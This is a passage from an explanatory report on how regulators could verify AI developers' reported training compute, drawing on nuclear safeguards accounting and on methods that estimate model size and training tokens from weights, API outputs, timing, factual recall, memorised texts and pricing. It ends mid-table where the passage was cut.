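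A stricter alarm line reduces false alarms but catches fewer false reports. At a 1% false alarm rate, the agency would flag about two honest developers instead of nine or ten, but it would catch seven of the ten false reports instead of nine. The agency can do better by checking twice. *Statistical methods*, an international standard for judging whether something meets a requirement, includes a two-stage procedure in which a second assessment reduces the risk of a wrong decision. If the agency ran a second check of the same quality on the 18 or 19 flagged reports, about eight false reports would still be flagged, and most likely one honest report or none. This works only if the errors of the two checks are independent.

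### How nuclear inspectors handle the same problem

Nuclear inspectors have compared declared quantities with uncertain measurements for decades. The operator of a plutonium processing plant adds up what came in, subtracts what went out and compares the result with what is in stock. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that MUF is never exactly zero, even when nothing is missing, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors look for a MUF that is too large for measurement error to explain.

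The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary describes a test much like the alarm line. Inspectors estimate the standard deviation of the MUF and typically treat a value more than two or three standard deviations from zero as significant. They choose the false alarm probability beforehand and keep it low, for example at 1%, because they have to investigate every alarm. In the 1970s an IAEA advisory group recommended a 5% false alarm rate and a detection probability of 90 to 95%, close to the values used above. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, stresses that the group offered these as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

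The IAEA once had its own version of the reliably detectable understatement. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula for the smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect:

E = 3.29 × σ × A

Here σ is the relative measurement error and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between two stocktakings. The 3.29 is the sum of 1.645 for the false alarm rate of 5% and 1.645 for a detection probability of 95%. For the Rokkasho plant in Japan, with a measurement error of 1% and one stocktaking a year, E came to 246 kg of plutonium. The IAEA's goal was to detect a loss of 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb.

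An inspector can't hope to estimate training compute with an error anywhere near as small as 1%. Even that error was too large at Rokkasho, because 8 kg was only about 0.1% of the plant's yearly throughput. Whether a check is accurate enough depends on the smallest understatement worth catching, which may be a factor of 1.5 or less near a compute threshold. The IAEA had dropped E from its criteria by 1991. Lyman notes that some saw this as a tightening of standards, but thinks it could equally have been a way to conceal how little the method could detect. An agency that checks compute reports would avoid that suspicion by publishing the smallest understatement each of its checks can reliably detect.

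Nuclear inspectors also match their methods to the size of the falsification. The IAEA recognizes gross defects, where most of the declared material is missing, bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing, and partial defects, which fall in between. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors look for missing items to find gross defects, use instruments with an error of 1–10% to find partial defects, and send samples for laboratory analysis, which has an error of 0.1–1%, to find bias defects. An agency could divide its work on compute similarly, with quick checks on every model for 50-fold understatements and closer examination of the few models whose reports are just below a threshold.

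According to Sandia National Laboratories, the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech found that dividing a nuclear plant's accounts into smaller areas and shorter periods doesn't improve the chance of detecting a loss spread across all of them, if the overall false alarm rate stays the same, and may reduce it. Smaller units do help to locate a loss. For compute, this suggests testing the total first, rather than giving pre-training, fine-tuning and data generation separate alarm lines, and then using the breakdown to find where a gap comes from.

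Alarms in the nuclear system have often gone unresolved for years. By 1994 a fuel plant at Tokaimura in Japan had 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, much of it apparently dust stuck inside the equipment. Lyman recounts that the IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed work boxes and measure the dust directly. The operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. In November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg was still unaccounted for.

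Some gaps come from the accounting rather than from missing material. In 2003 Japan admitted a cumulative gap of 206 kg at the reprocessing plant on the same site. A few months later it attributed 147 kg to plutonium in waste and fuel casings and to radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could measure those categories so exactly. A developer whose report is flagged could similarly attribute the gap to operations that the rules exclude, and an inspector would need records to test that explanation.

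### Where the rule can fail

The numbers above depend on a normal distribution with a known σ, but an inspector usually has to estimate σ from a handful of models whose compute is public. The laboratory in the nandrolone example had to estimate σ from only ten test samples, so OIML has it use a multiplier of 1.83 instead of 1.645. For a compute check tested on ten models, this would raise the alarm line from 5 to about 6.

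A small sample also provides little evidence about extreme errors. If a few honest models are very unusual, perhaps because a new training method makes them look much larger than they are, false alarms will be more common than one in twenty, however carefully the inspector calculated σ. Falsification can change the distribution of errors too. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a paper on nuclear accounting, warns that when a plant falsifies its data, the test statistics become more spread out and can depart markedly from a normal distribution. Detection rates that assume normal errors with an unchanged spread may then be wrong.

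A check can also err in the same direction for every model. If its estimates are all 50% too high, an alarm line of 5 will flag 11% of honest reports instead of 5%. If they are all 50% too low (for example, because the check misses generated data), it will flag only about 1% of honest reports, but it will also catch fewer lies. The IAEA calls this systematic error and points out that repeating a measurement doesn't reduce it. Testing the check on models whose training compute is known makes it possible to correct the error, as long as those models resemble the one being inspected.

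The developer may also know the rule. If it knows the error factor is 5, it can understate its compute by a factor of 2 and expect a flag only 17% of the time. The IAEA calls the nuclear version of this "diversion into MUF". A plant removes an amount small enough to pass for measurement error, so it doesn't need to falsify its records.

A developer that can run the check itself is in an even better position. Suppose its true compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and it runs the inspector's test on its own model and gets 2 × 10^25. It then knows any report above 4 × 10^24 will pass. The inspector has no chance of flagging an understatement by a factor of 10, rather than the nominal 76%, because the developer saw the test's error before choosing what to report.

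The inspector can make this harder by keeping part of the test secret or by choosing the test questions after the developer files its report. But new questions change only the random part of the error. If the way the developer built a model makes it look small in every version of the test, the developer can discover that by running its own test.

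## Estimate compute from the model's weights

An inspector who has the weights can count the model's parameters (N) almost exactly instead of inferring the number through the API. Nearly all the error in the 6ND estimate then comes from D, the number of training tokens, which the weights file doesn't record.

### What an inspector can read from the file

A weights file is a set of named tables of numbers, and multiplying a table's dimensions gives the number of weights it holds. A layer that turns 8,192 inputs into 28,672 outputs has about 235 million weights. Adding up the weights in all the tables gives the total parameter count. Epoch AI does the same arithmetic when it has only a description of a model. For the original Transformer of 2017, it gets 210 million parameters, while the designers reported 213 million.

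Some weights, such as those in an embedding table, aren't used in multiplications. The table holds a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the computer only looks up the row it needs, so Epoch AI counts no operations for it. Embeddings account for 62 million of the 210 million parameters in the 2017 Transformer, but usually only a percent or two of the parameters in a model with 70 billion.

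In a mixture-of-experts model, the inspector has to count the experts' parameters separately, because each token uses only some of the experts. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight of them per token. The experts hold about 29 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters. Each token uses one sixteenth of those, plus the 1.5 billion parameters outside the experts, which makes 3.3 billion active parameters. The number of experts used per token is a setting in the configuration file that comes with the weights, and someone could edit it. Changing it from eight to four would lower the active count to 2.4 billion and the compute estimate by over a quarter. Running the model at several settings should expose the change, since its predictions ought to be best near the setting the developer used in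 training.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, is a harder case. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in a lookup memory. It uses 8 billion parameters per token to read a prompt and 16 billion to write an answer. Training requires a prediction after every token, which takes both halves of the network, so 16 billion is the better value for N. With DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 748 billion parameters would give 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the EU and Californian thresholds.

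The file also shows the number format of the weights. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an earlier model, stores its experts as 4-bit numbers and most other weights as 8-bit numbers. The stored format is only a hint about the format used in training, because developers often convert the weights afterwards. Files also commonly pack two 4-bit weights into one byte, so a program that counts each byte as one parameter will miss half of the 4-bit weights.

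Further training changes the values of the weights but not their number. Even if an inspector could identify every document in the training data, they wouldn't know how many times the developer had used each one or how much reinforcement learning had followed.

The file also doesn't show whether the model was always the same size. According to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public table of open models, the developer of Falcon 3 10B trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, enlarged it to 10 billion parameters and trained it on 2 trillion more tokens. Estimating compute from the final size and all 16 trillion tokens gives 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third more than the 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP from adding up the two stages.

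### One file on both sides of the threshold

Training a dense model (one in which every parameter is active) with 70 billion parameters takes 6 × 70 billion = 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists three such models trained on very different numbers of tokens: Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022), Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) and Llama 3 70B (Meta, 2024). The last two rows below are hypothetical.

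| Model | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| At the EU threshold | 24 trillion | 340 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| A longer run | 40 trillion | 571 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

A developer that trained a model on 40 trillion tokens could report 15 trillion, an understatement by a factor of 2.7, and the model's parameter count would be consistent with both figures. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens in 2025, so the larger figure is realistic.

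Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has released such a pair. It trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, then continued training the same base model on about 15 trillion more to make Kimi K2.5. Both models have a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Training compute nearly doubled, from 3.0 × 10^24 to 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

### How many tokens developers use

Without a count, the inspector can assume that the developer followed the same practice as other developers. The tracker, Epoch AI's table and DeepSeek's own figures for V4.1-Flash together give both numbers for 16 open models from 2025 and 2026 with more than 10 billion active parameters. The table below lists eight of them.

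| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 188 |
| MiniMax-01 | 46 billion | 12 trillion | 261 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 713 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 953 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,125 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 2,353 |
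| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 2,813 |

(The tracker's own ratio column divides by total parameters, which gives 22 for DeepSeek-V3 instead of 400, so an inspector has to recalculate it.)

The ratio varies by a factor of 15 across the 16 models, with a geometric mean of about 800. Its standard deviation is 0.38 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to an error factor of 4.2, or nearly 5 after correcting for the small sample.

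The ratio of tokens to parameters is a worse guide than the token count. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, on the same 36 trillion tokens, so the ratio within that family mostly reflects model size. The token counts of the 16 models range only from 6 to 45 trillion, with a geometric mean of about 20 trillion. An inspector who assumed 20 trillion tokens would have an error factor of 2.8, or 3.1 with the small-sample correction.

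For the 70-billion-parameter model, the two methods give estimates on opposite sides of the EU threshold. Assuming 800 tokens per parameter gives 56 trillion tokens and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, while assuming 20 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under it. The second method is more plausible here because no model in the sample has more than 46 billion active parameters, and applying the ratio to a larger model assumes that developers find proportionally more data when they build a bigger network.

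The sample has other weaknesses. Several of the models share training data, and by the 6ND rule none of the 16 is above 10^25 FLOP, so the sample includes none of the models that the EU's systemic-risk duties are meant for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, so an inspector who relied on last year's ratios could be off by a factor of three from that growth alone.

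### Measuring the loss instead

The inspector could also run the model on ordinary text and measure its loss, the average penalty for poor predictions of the next token, which falls as D grows. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for this with Chinchilla in 2022: loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28. With 70 billion parameters, it gives 1.86 at 15 trillion tokens and 1.84 at 40 trillion, a difference of about 1%. If the measured loss were 0.02 too high or too low, the inspector would mistake 15 trillion tokens for 7 trillion or 40 trillion. The formula's constants were also fitted to DeepMind's data and its way of splitting text into tokens. Cleaner data, a different mix of code and prose, or later fine-tuning could each shift the loss by more than 1%, and the inspector wouldn't know how much to correct for. DeepSeek, for example, found that the base version of V4.1-Flash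 was about as good as that of the larger V4-Pro at knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a quarter of the active parameters, and attributed this partly to better training data.

### Reading training history from the weights

Training leaves statistical traces in a network's weights, and researchers have used them to infer its training setup. This works on small networks when there are many similar ones to compare. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 networks in varied ways and saved 320,000 snapshots of their weights. They then trained other networks to identify properties of the training setup from a small sample of the weights.

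In the same year, *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* (2020) showed how to track the number of passes a network had made through its training data. The networks were tiny, with 196 inputs each, and those within a collection differed only in their random starting point. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) describes later methods that predict accuracy, training time and settings, again within purpose-built collections. Building such a collection for large models would take an impractical amount of compute. A hundred models with 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

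The size of a large model's weights is the simplest trace of training to measure. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, fitted a standard statistical curve, described by a shape and a scale, to the weights of 12 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. In the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, the median shape was between 1.186 and 1.204 in every model, although the disclosed training token counts ranged from 300 billion to 36 trillion. Random weights before any training give about 1.20, so the shape doesn't show how much training a model has had.

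The scale changes during training, but other things affect it more than the token count does. OLMo-1-7B and OLMo-2-7B have the same published learning rate (the size of each correction) and weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the weights). Their developer trained OLMo-1-7B on 2.5 trillion tokens and OLMo-2-7B on about 4 trillion, yet the scale is five times larger in OLMo-2-7B. Llama 3 8B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, but its scale is between theirs.

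The scale doesn't rise steadily either. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, one group of weights peaked early and ended 46% below its peak. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (Ding, 2026) attributes this rise and fall to a shifting balance between updates that enlarge the weights and decay that shrinks them. A single measurement can therefore match two different points in the same run.

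One statistic in the 12-model study looks more promising. In the attention layers of five Pythia models, the shape drifts roughly in line with the product of training steps, learning rate and weight decay. But all five models were trained for the same number of steps on 300 billion tokens, so differences in the drift reflect learning rate and model size. To get a token count from the drift, an inspector would need the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of tokens per step.

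The most precise result of this kind predicts the weights from the data, whereas an inspector would need to do the reverse. *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training* (Ding, 2026) estimates the scale of Pythia-70M's weights with an error of 5.7% on held-out runs. The calculation requires the learning rate and a measure of how predictable the training text is, and it overestimates the growth in weight scale for code.

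**Spectra.** A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and the list of these stretch factors is its spectrum. After training, the spectrum is often heavy-tailed, meaning the matrix stretches a few directions far more than the rest. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) compares test accuracy with a score calculated from the spectrum of the final layer alone, where a lower score means a better model. The correlation was −0.66 across six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion. The Pythia models were all trained on the same number of tokens, so differences in token count can't explain their correlation.

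The score followed test error much more closely within a single run, with a correlation of 0.986 for Pythia-1B. But Wilson and colleagues got that fit by setting one constant using the checkpoint with the lowest test error, which an inspector who has only the final file can't do.

Even a perfect measure of a model's quality wouldn't give its training token count. *EMO* (2026), a paper on a mixture-of-experts model, describes a comparison model trained on 1 trillion tokens that consistently beat OLMoE, an older model trained on 5 trillion tokens of the same data. The paper attributes the gain to a few changes in architecture. An inspector who estimated the token counts from quality would have missed this fivefold difference.

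Some measures also level off long before training ends. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) tracks how steeply a model's scores for possible next tokens fall from the best candidate down. This steepness is a property of the output, not of the weights, but it illustrates the problem. In two Pythia models, the exponent describing it rose from about 0.2 at the start to about 1.5 by step 8,000, then only to about 1.6 over the remaining 94% of the run, which ended at step 143,000.

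**Data mixtures.** *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) recovers what share of a model's fine-tuning data came from each category, such as sports or business news. The method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which it blends in 15 proportions to imitate the missing stages in between. For each blend, it measures how strongly sample texts from each category would push the weights towards their final values. A small neural network then converts these measurements into shares.

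Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 Small, which have a little over 100 million parameters each, with 5,000 training examples per run. The average error in each estimated share of the training data was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for guessing that all shares are equal. Shares add up to one however much data the developer used, so they don't reveal the total. On GPT-2, WARP worked about equally well after 9, 12 and 18 passes through the data. This is useful for estimating shares, but it suggests that the signal depends little on the length of training. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) has the related aim of finding substitute texts that train a similar model, and it doesn't recover the amount of data either.

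No published method appears to recover the token count of a large language model from its finished weights. The method in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) can certify a training run by replaying parts of it, but only with the trainer's cooperation.

### The error factor an inspector can claim

If the inspector has a token count from a source that the developer doesn't control, the 6ND estimate is quite precise. The remaining errors come from attention, embeddings and changes of size during training. These added 6% to the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. For Llama 3 70B, Epoch AI's own figure of 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP is 25% above the 6ND estimate. An error factor of 1.3 is therefore reasonable. With the alarm line raised for the EU's 30% margin, the check reliably detects understatements by a factor of 2.1. It can do this for the legal total only if the trusted records also cover reinforcement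 learning and generated data. Such records will be rare, because the developer usually keeps the only logs of its training data.

Without a trusted token count, the inspector can assume 20 trillion tokens. The 16 open models support an error factor of about 3 for pre-training. The factor should be larger for the total compute figure that the law requires, because the inspector can't tell from the file how many operations went into generating data, and closed models may not resemble open ones. A factor of 4 seems fair, though that is a judgement, not a measurement. The check would then reliably detect an understatement only if it were by a factor of about 12 or more.

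The check is most useful for very large and very small models. A model with fewer than about 20 billion active parameters gets an estimate below 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so its whole interval lies under the EU threshold of 10^25. A model with more than about 330 billion gets an estimate above 4 × 10^25, and the inspector would flag any report below 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B is in this second group, so the check would have caught Meta if it had reported a figure just under the threshold. For the 10^26 threshold, the corresponding sizes are about 210 billion and 3.3 trillion active parameters, so the check can clear many models but will hardly ever flag one.

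The 70-billion-parameter model is in between. Its estimated training compute is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, with an interval from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.4 × 10^25. The inspector would accept any report above the lower end, so a developer that trained the model on 40 trillion tokens could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP and pass.

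## Estimate compute through the model's API

An inspector who can only send queries has to infer the parameter count from what the API returns. The training token count is as uncertain as it is for an inspector who has the weights. Researchers have tried to infer a model's size from the probabilities and response times of its answers, the obscure facts it gets right, its recall of famous books, and the price and speed of the service. Most of these methods estimate total parameters, but training compute depends on the active ones.

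### Width, from output probabilities

The last layer of a language model turns a list of d numbers into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary can have over 100,000 tokens, while d, the model's width or hidden dimension, is usually a few thousand. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same d patterns. If an inspector collects scores in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token, the number of independent rows (the table's rank) can't exceed d. With enough prompts, the rank equals the width.

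In 2024, two research groups, led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson, showed that this works through an API. They used a setting called logit bias, which lets a customer raise or lower the score of a chosen token. In one version, the inspector notes the log-probability y of the most likely token, lowers the score of some other token by 1, and sends the prompt again. If the log-probability of the most likely token is now y′, the other token's original probability was

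p = (e^(y − y′) − 1) / (e^(−1) − 1)

Repeating this for every token fills one row of the table. Most providers have since removed or restricted the setting.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called NightVision that works without logit bias. It needs only response times and the log-probability of each token the model generates. Because the API shows a token's probability only when the model generates that token, the inspector has to keep sampling until the same few thousand tokens have appeared for every prompt. Ordinary prompts don't work because they keep producing the same few words. Ellis and colleagues instead wrote 20,000 prompts of five random characters each, including Braille and emoji, which a very wide range of tokens could follow. They sampled each prompt up to a million times,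 then dropped prompts and tokens with missing values until the remaining table was complete.

Models compute with rounded numbers, which adds noise and makes the rank harder to determine. NightVision looks for the point where the signal fades into this noise. On 32 open models, its estimate of the width was off by 23% on average, and by 9% on mixture-of-experts models. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. The worst errors were between 49% and 64%, possibly because even a million samples per prompt were too few.

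The method needs more than 2 × 10^11 tokens for a model with billions of parameters. At the price Willison (2026) gives for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 per million input tokens, that would cost at least $1.6 million. The logit-bias method needs 12 to 190 times fewer tokens. The European Commission could avoid most of the expense by requiring the provider to return full scores, but it could also ask for the weights.

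### Depth, from response times

To get from width to size, the inspector also needs the number of layers, L. A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and in standard attention it compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the prompt length ℓ. NightVision sends long prompts, asks for very short answers, and models the response time as

T ≈ β × L × d × ℓ² + α

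The inspector fits α and β on open models with known dimensions and then solves for L. If the model has the same proportions as Llama 3 8B, its parameter count is

P ≈ 13 × L × d² + 2 × V × d

where V is the size of the vocabulary. For Llama 3 8B itself, with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and about 128,000 tokens, this gives 8.0 billion.

When Ellis and colleagues supplied the true width, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models above 3 billion parameters. With NightVision's own estimate of the width, the average error in the parameter count was about 65%. This average is hard to convert into an error factor, because an estimate 65% too high is off by a factor of 1.65, while one 65% too low is off by a factor of 2.9. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the error factor is between 3 and 9.

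The error would probably be larger for a commercial model. The largest model in the test had 30 billion parameters, and the researchers used each model's true layer proportions where they had them. An inspector of a closed model wouldn't have those proportions. The 13 in the formula is also wrong for mixture-of-experts models, and the researchers didn't test the timing method on commercial-style deployments of them.

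The timing formula is wrong for some current models. Epoch AI measured how long several models took to produce their first token after prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6 Astra, the time curved upwards with prompt length, as the formula predicts. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, it rose in a straight line, by about 13 seconds per million tokens, with no detectable squared term. Applying the formula to Sonnet 5 would therefore give an estimate of roughly zero layers.

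A likely reason is that developers have adopted forms of attention that need less compute. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, for example, use full attention in only one of every four layers. Changes between versions can also mislead an inspector. The squared term was 59% smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol, so an inspector using the formula would conclude that OpenAI had removed more than half of the layers.

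### Size, from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from the share of obscure questions it answers correctly. A model can get better at reasoning without getting bigger, but it can't work out a fact like the founding year of a small museum by reasoning. It has to store that fact in its weights, and earlier studies estimated that weights can hold 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

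The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. Many of the harder ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or from the publication records of computer scientists. A typical question gives a researcher's name and asks for their field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. After removing 89 questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer on file, Li scored 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a line:

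accuracy = 0.159 × log10(total parameters) + constant

Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points of accuracy, and the inspector inverts this formula to estimate size from accuracy. Small changes in accuracy have a large effect on the estimate. A difference of five points changes it by a factor of 2.

Li tested the method by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction. If the errors were normally distributed on a log scale, that median would imply a factor of only 2.6, so large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. The method estimated 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

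Size explains 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91), but that figure is inflated because the models' sizes span four orders of magnitude. Among the mixture-of-experts models alone, size explains 67%. The models that matter most to regulators are at the top of the range, where Li had few models to calibrate against: open models of only two sizes at or above about a trillion parameters. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

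The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) reran the analysis and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This inflated the scores of small models, which often guess wrong and lose points for it. The reanalysis also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Fixing both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion and raised the error factor from 3.0 to 5.7.

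In reply, Li listed other reasonable scoring choices that put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The current version simplifies the scoring by dropping the penalty for wrong answers. But the estimate still depends on that choice, and the error factor of 3.2 doesn't include the uncertainty about whether to drop the penalty.

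Refusals can also make a model look smaller than it is, because a model that declines to answer gets no credit for facts it may have stored. The estimate is about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning, and 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, down from 72.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the refusal rate in one of the hard tiers rose from 15% to 85%. On the fitted line, that 21.5-point drop corresponds to a 22-fold difference in size. Better prompts might recover some of the missing answers, but nobody has yet shown how many.

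Wrong answers can also help show whether two models share weights. Models that do often give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, while independently trained models almost never do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same answer to 56% of the questions that both got wrong, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did so on fewer than 10%. An inspector can use this to judge whether a new product came from a new training run or from further work on an old one. If it came from further work, the old run's compute belongs in the total. Each comparison rests on only 7 to 71 shared errors, so the results are a reason to ask the developer but don't prove where a model came from.

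### A lower bound, from famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures how well a model recalls texts that almost every large training set contains, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Each query gives the model 4 to 24 consecutive words from one of 37 such texts and asks for the next word. The test takes 123,000 queries but only a few million tokens, which would cost around $100 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices.

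Nikolić combines the results into a single index and relates it to size using 19 open dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. When he predicted each model's size from the other 18, every prediction was within a factor of 2 of the true size. He therefore halves the estimate to get a lower bound. A separate test compares two models text by text to decide which is larger, and about 90% of its positive findings were correct. He uses the higher of the two results as the final bound.

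The bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models in the study, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, with no pattern an inspector could use to correct them. Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't recall more than a dense model with the same total parameter count, but the result for WizardLM-2 8x22B contradicts this. The model has 176 billion parameters, and its estimate before halving was 302 billion, so the bound would have failed without the halving.

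For GPT-4.1, Nikolić gets a lower bound of 111 billion parameters, while Li uses factual questions to estimate 2.2 trillion, with a range of 677 billion to 6.9 trillion. The two results are barely compatible. If the lower bound is at least 11% of GPT-4.1's size, as it was for every open model tested, GPT-4.1 has at most about a trillion parameters, which is near the bottom of Li's range.

A lower bound on total parameters leaves a wide range of possible training compute. Nikolić estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters. If a model of exactly that size used 3% of its parameters per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training compute would be 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. If it used all of them, the figure would be 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

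### Size, from price and speed

The cost of running a model depends heavily on its active parameters, so price and speed are closer to what the 6ND rule needs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Epoch AI estimated the size of GPT-4o from its speed of 100 to 150 tokens per second and its price of $10 per million tokens. Thompson, who maintains a public table of AI models, quotes Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who said that an estimate of about 200 billion total parameters for an OpenAI model "could easily be off by a factor of 2". This range is Erdil's judgement and has not been tested as a 90% interval. Li also puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of 2 or more, because outsiders don't know the provider's hardware, its software or how many queries it processes together.

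Speed depends mainly on the ratio of active parameters to chips. Reading a prompt takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 50 billion active parameters on 16 chips takes about as long as one with 200 billion on 64. To tell them apart, the inspector would have to know how many chips are serving the query. Busy servers also add noise, and when Epoch AI timed Claude Opus 5, the delays varied considerably even for prompts of the same length.

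Price gives at best an upper limit on a model's size, and usually a very loose one. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 50% utilisation, the $8 that OpenAI charges for reading a million tokens would pay for about 7 × 10^18 operations, enough for a model with 3.6 trillion active parameters. The limit is loose because providers charge for much more than chip time and also consider their competitors' prices. Willison notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and that their predecessors both cost $10 and $50.

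Researchers can check the link between price and size directly with open models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares prices across companies that host open models and finds that neither total nor active parameters fully explain them. Many prices are close to the developer's own, while speed varies widely between hosts. A service can also become faster and cheaper without the model changing size, since companies such as OpenAI continually optimise the software that runs their models.

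### From size to training compute

Factual recall depends on total parameters because a mixture-of-experts model stores facts across all its experts. For these models, Li found that total parameters explain 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters only 41%. Using the total in the 6ND rule would overstate DeepSeek-V3's compute 18-fold, so the inspector has to estimate the active share as well:

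C ≈ 6 × total parameters × active share × token count

In twelve open mixture-of-experts models with published sizes, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and several Qwen models, the share of parameters active per token ranges from 3% to 16%, with a geometric mean of about 7% and a standard deviation of 0.26 orders of magnitude. The API doesn't show the training token count either, so the inspector again has to assume about 20 trillion.

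An error budget adds up these uncertainties. Reasonable values of σ are:

- **Total parameters:** 0.29, which corresponds to an error factor of 3, slightly better than the measured 3.2.
- **Active share:** 0.25, rounded down from 0.26.
- **Token count:** 0.25, slightly less than the 0.27 that open models show.

If the three errors are independent, their squares add:

σ = √(0.29² + 0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.46

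This gives an error factor of about 5.6, so an inspector can reliably detect an understatement only if it is about 22-fold or more. For an inspector who has the weights but no trusted token count, the error factor is about 4 and the reliably detectable understatement is about 12-fold or more. The next table shows how these figures change with what the inspector knows.

| Situation | σ | Error factor | Reliably detectable understatement |
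|---|---|---|---|
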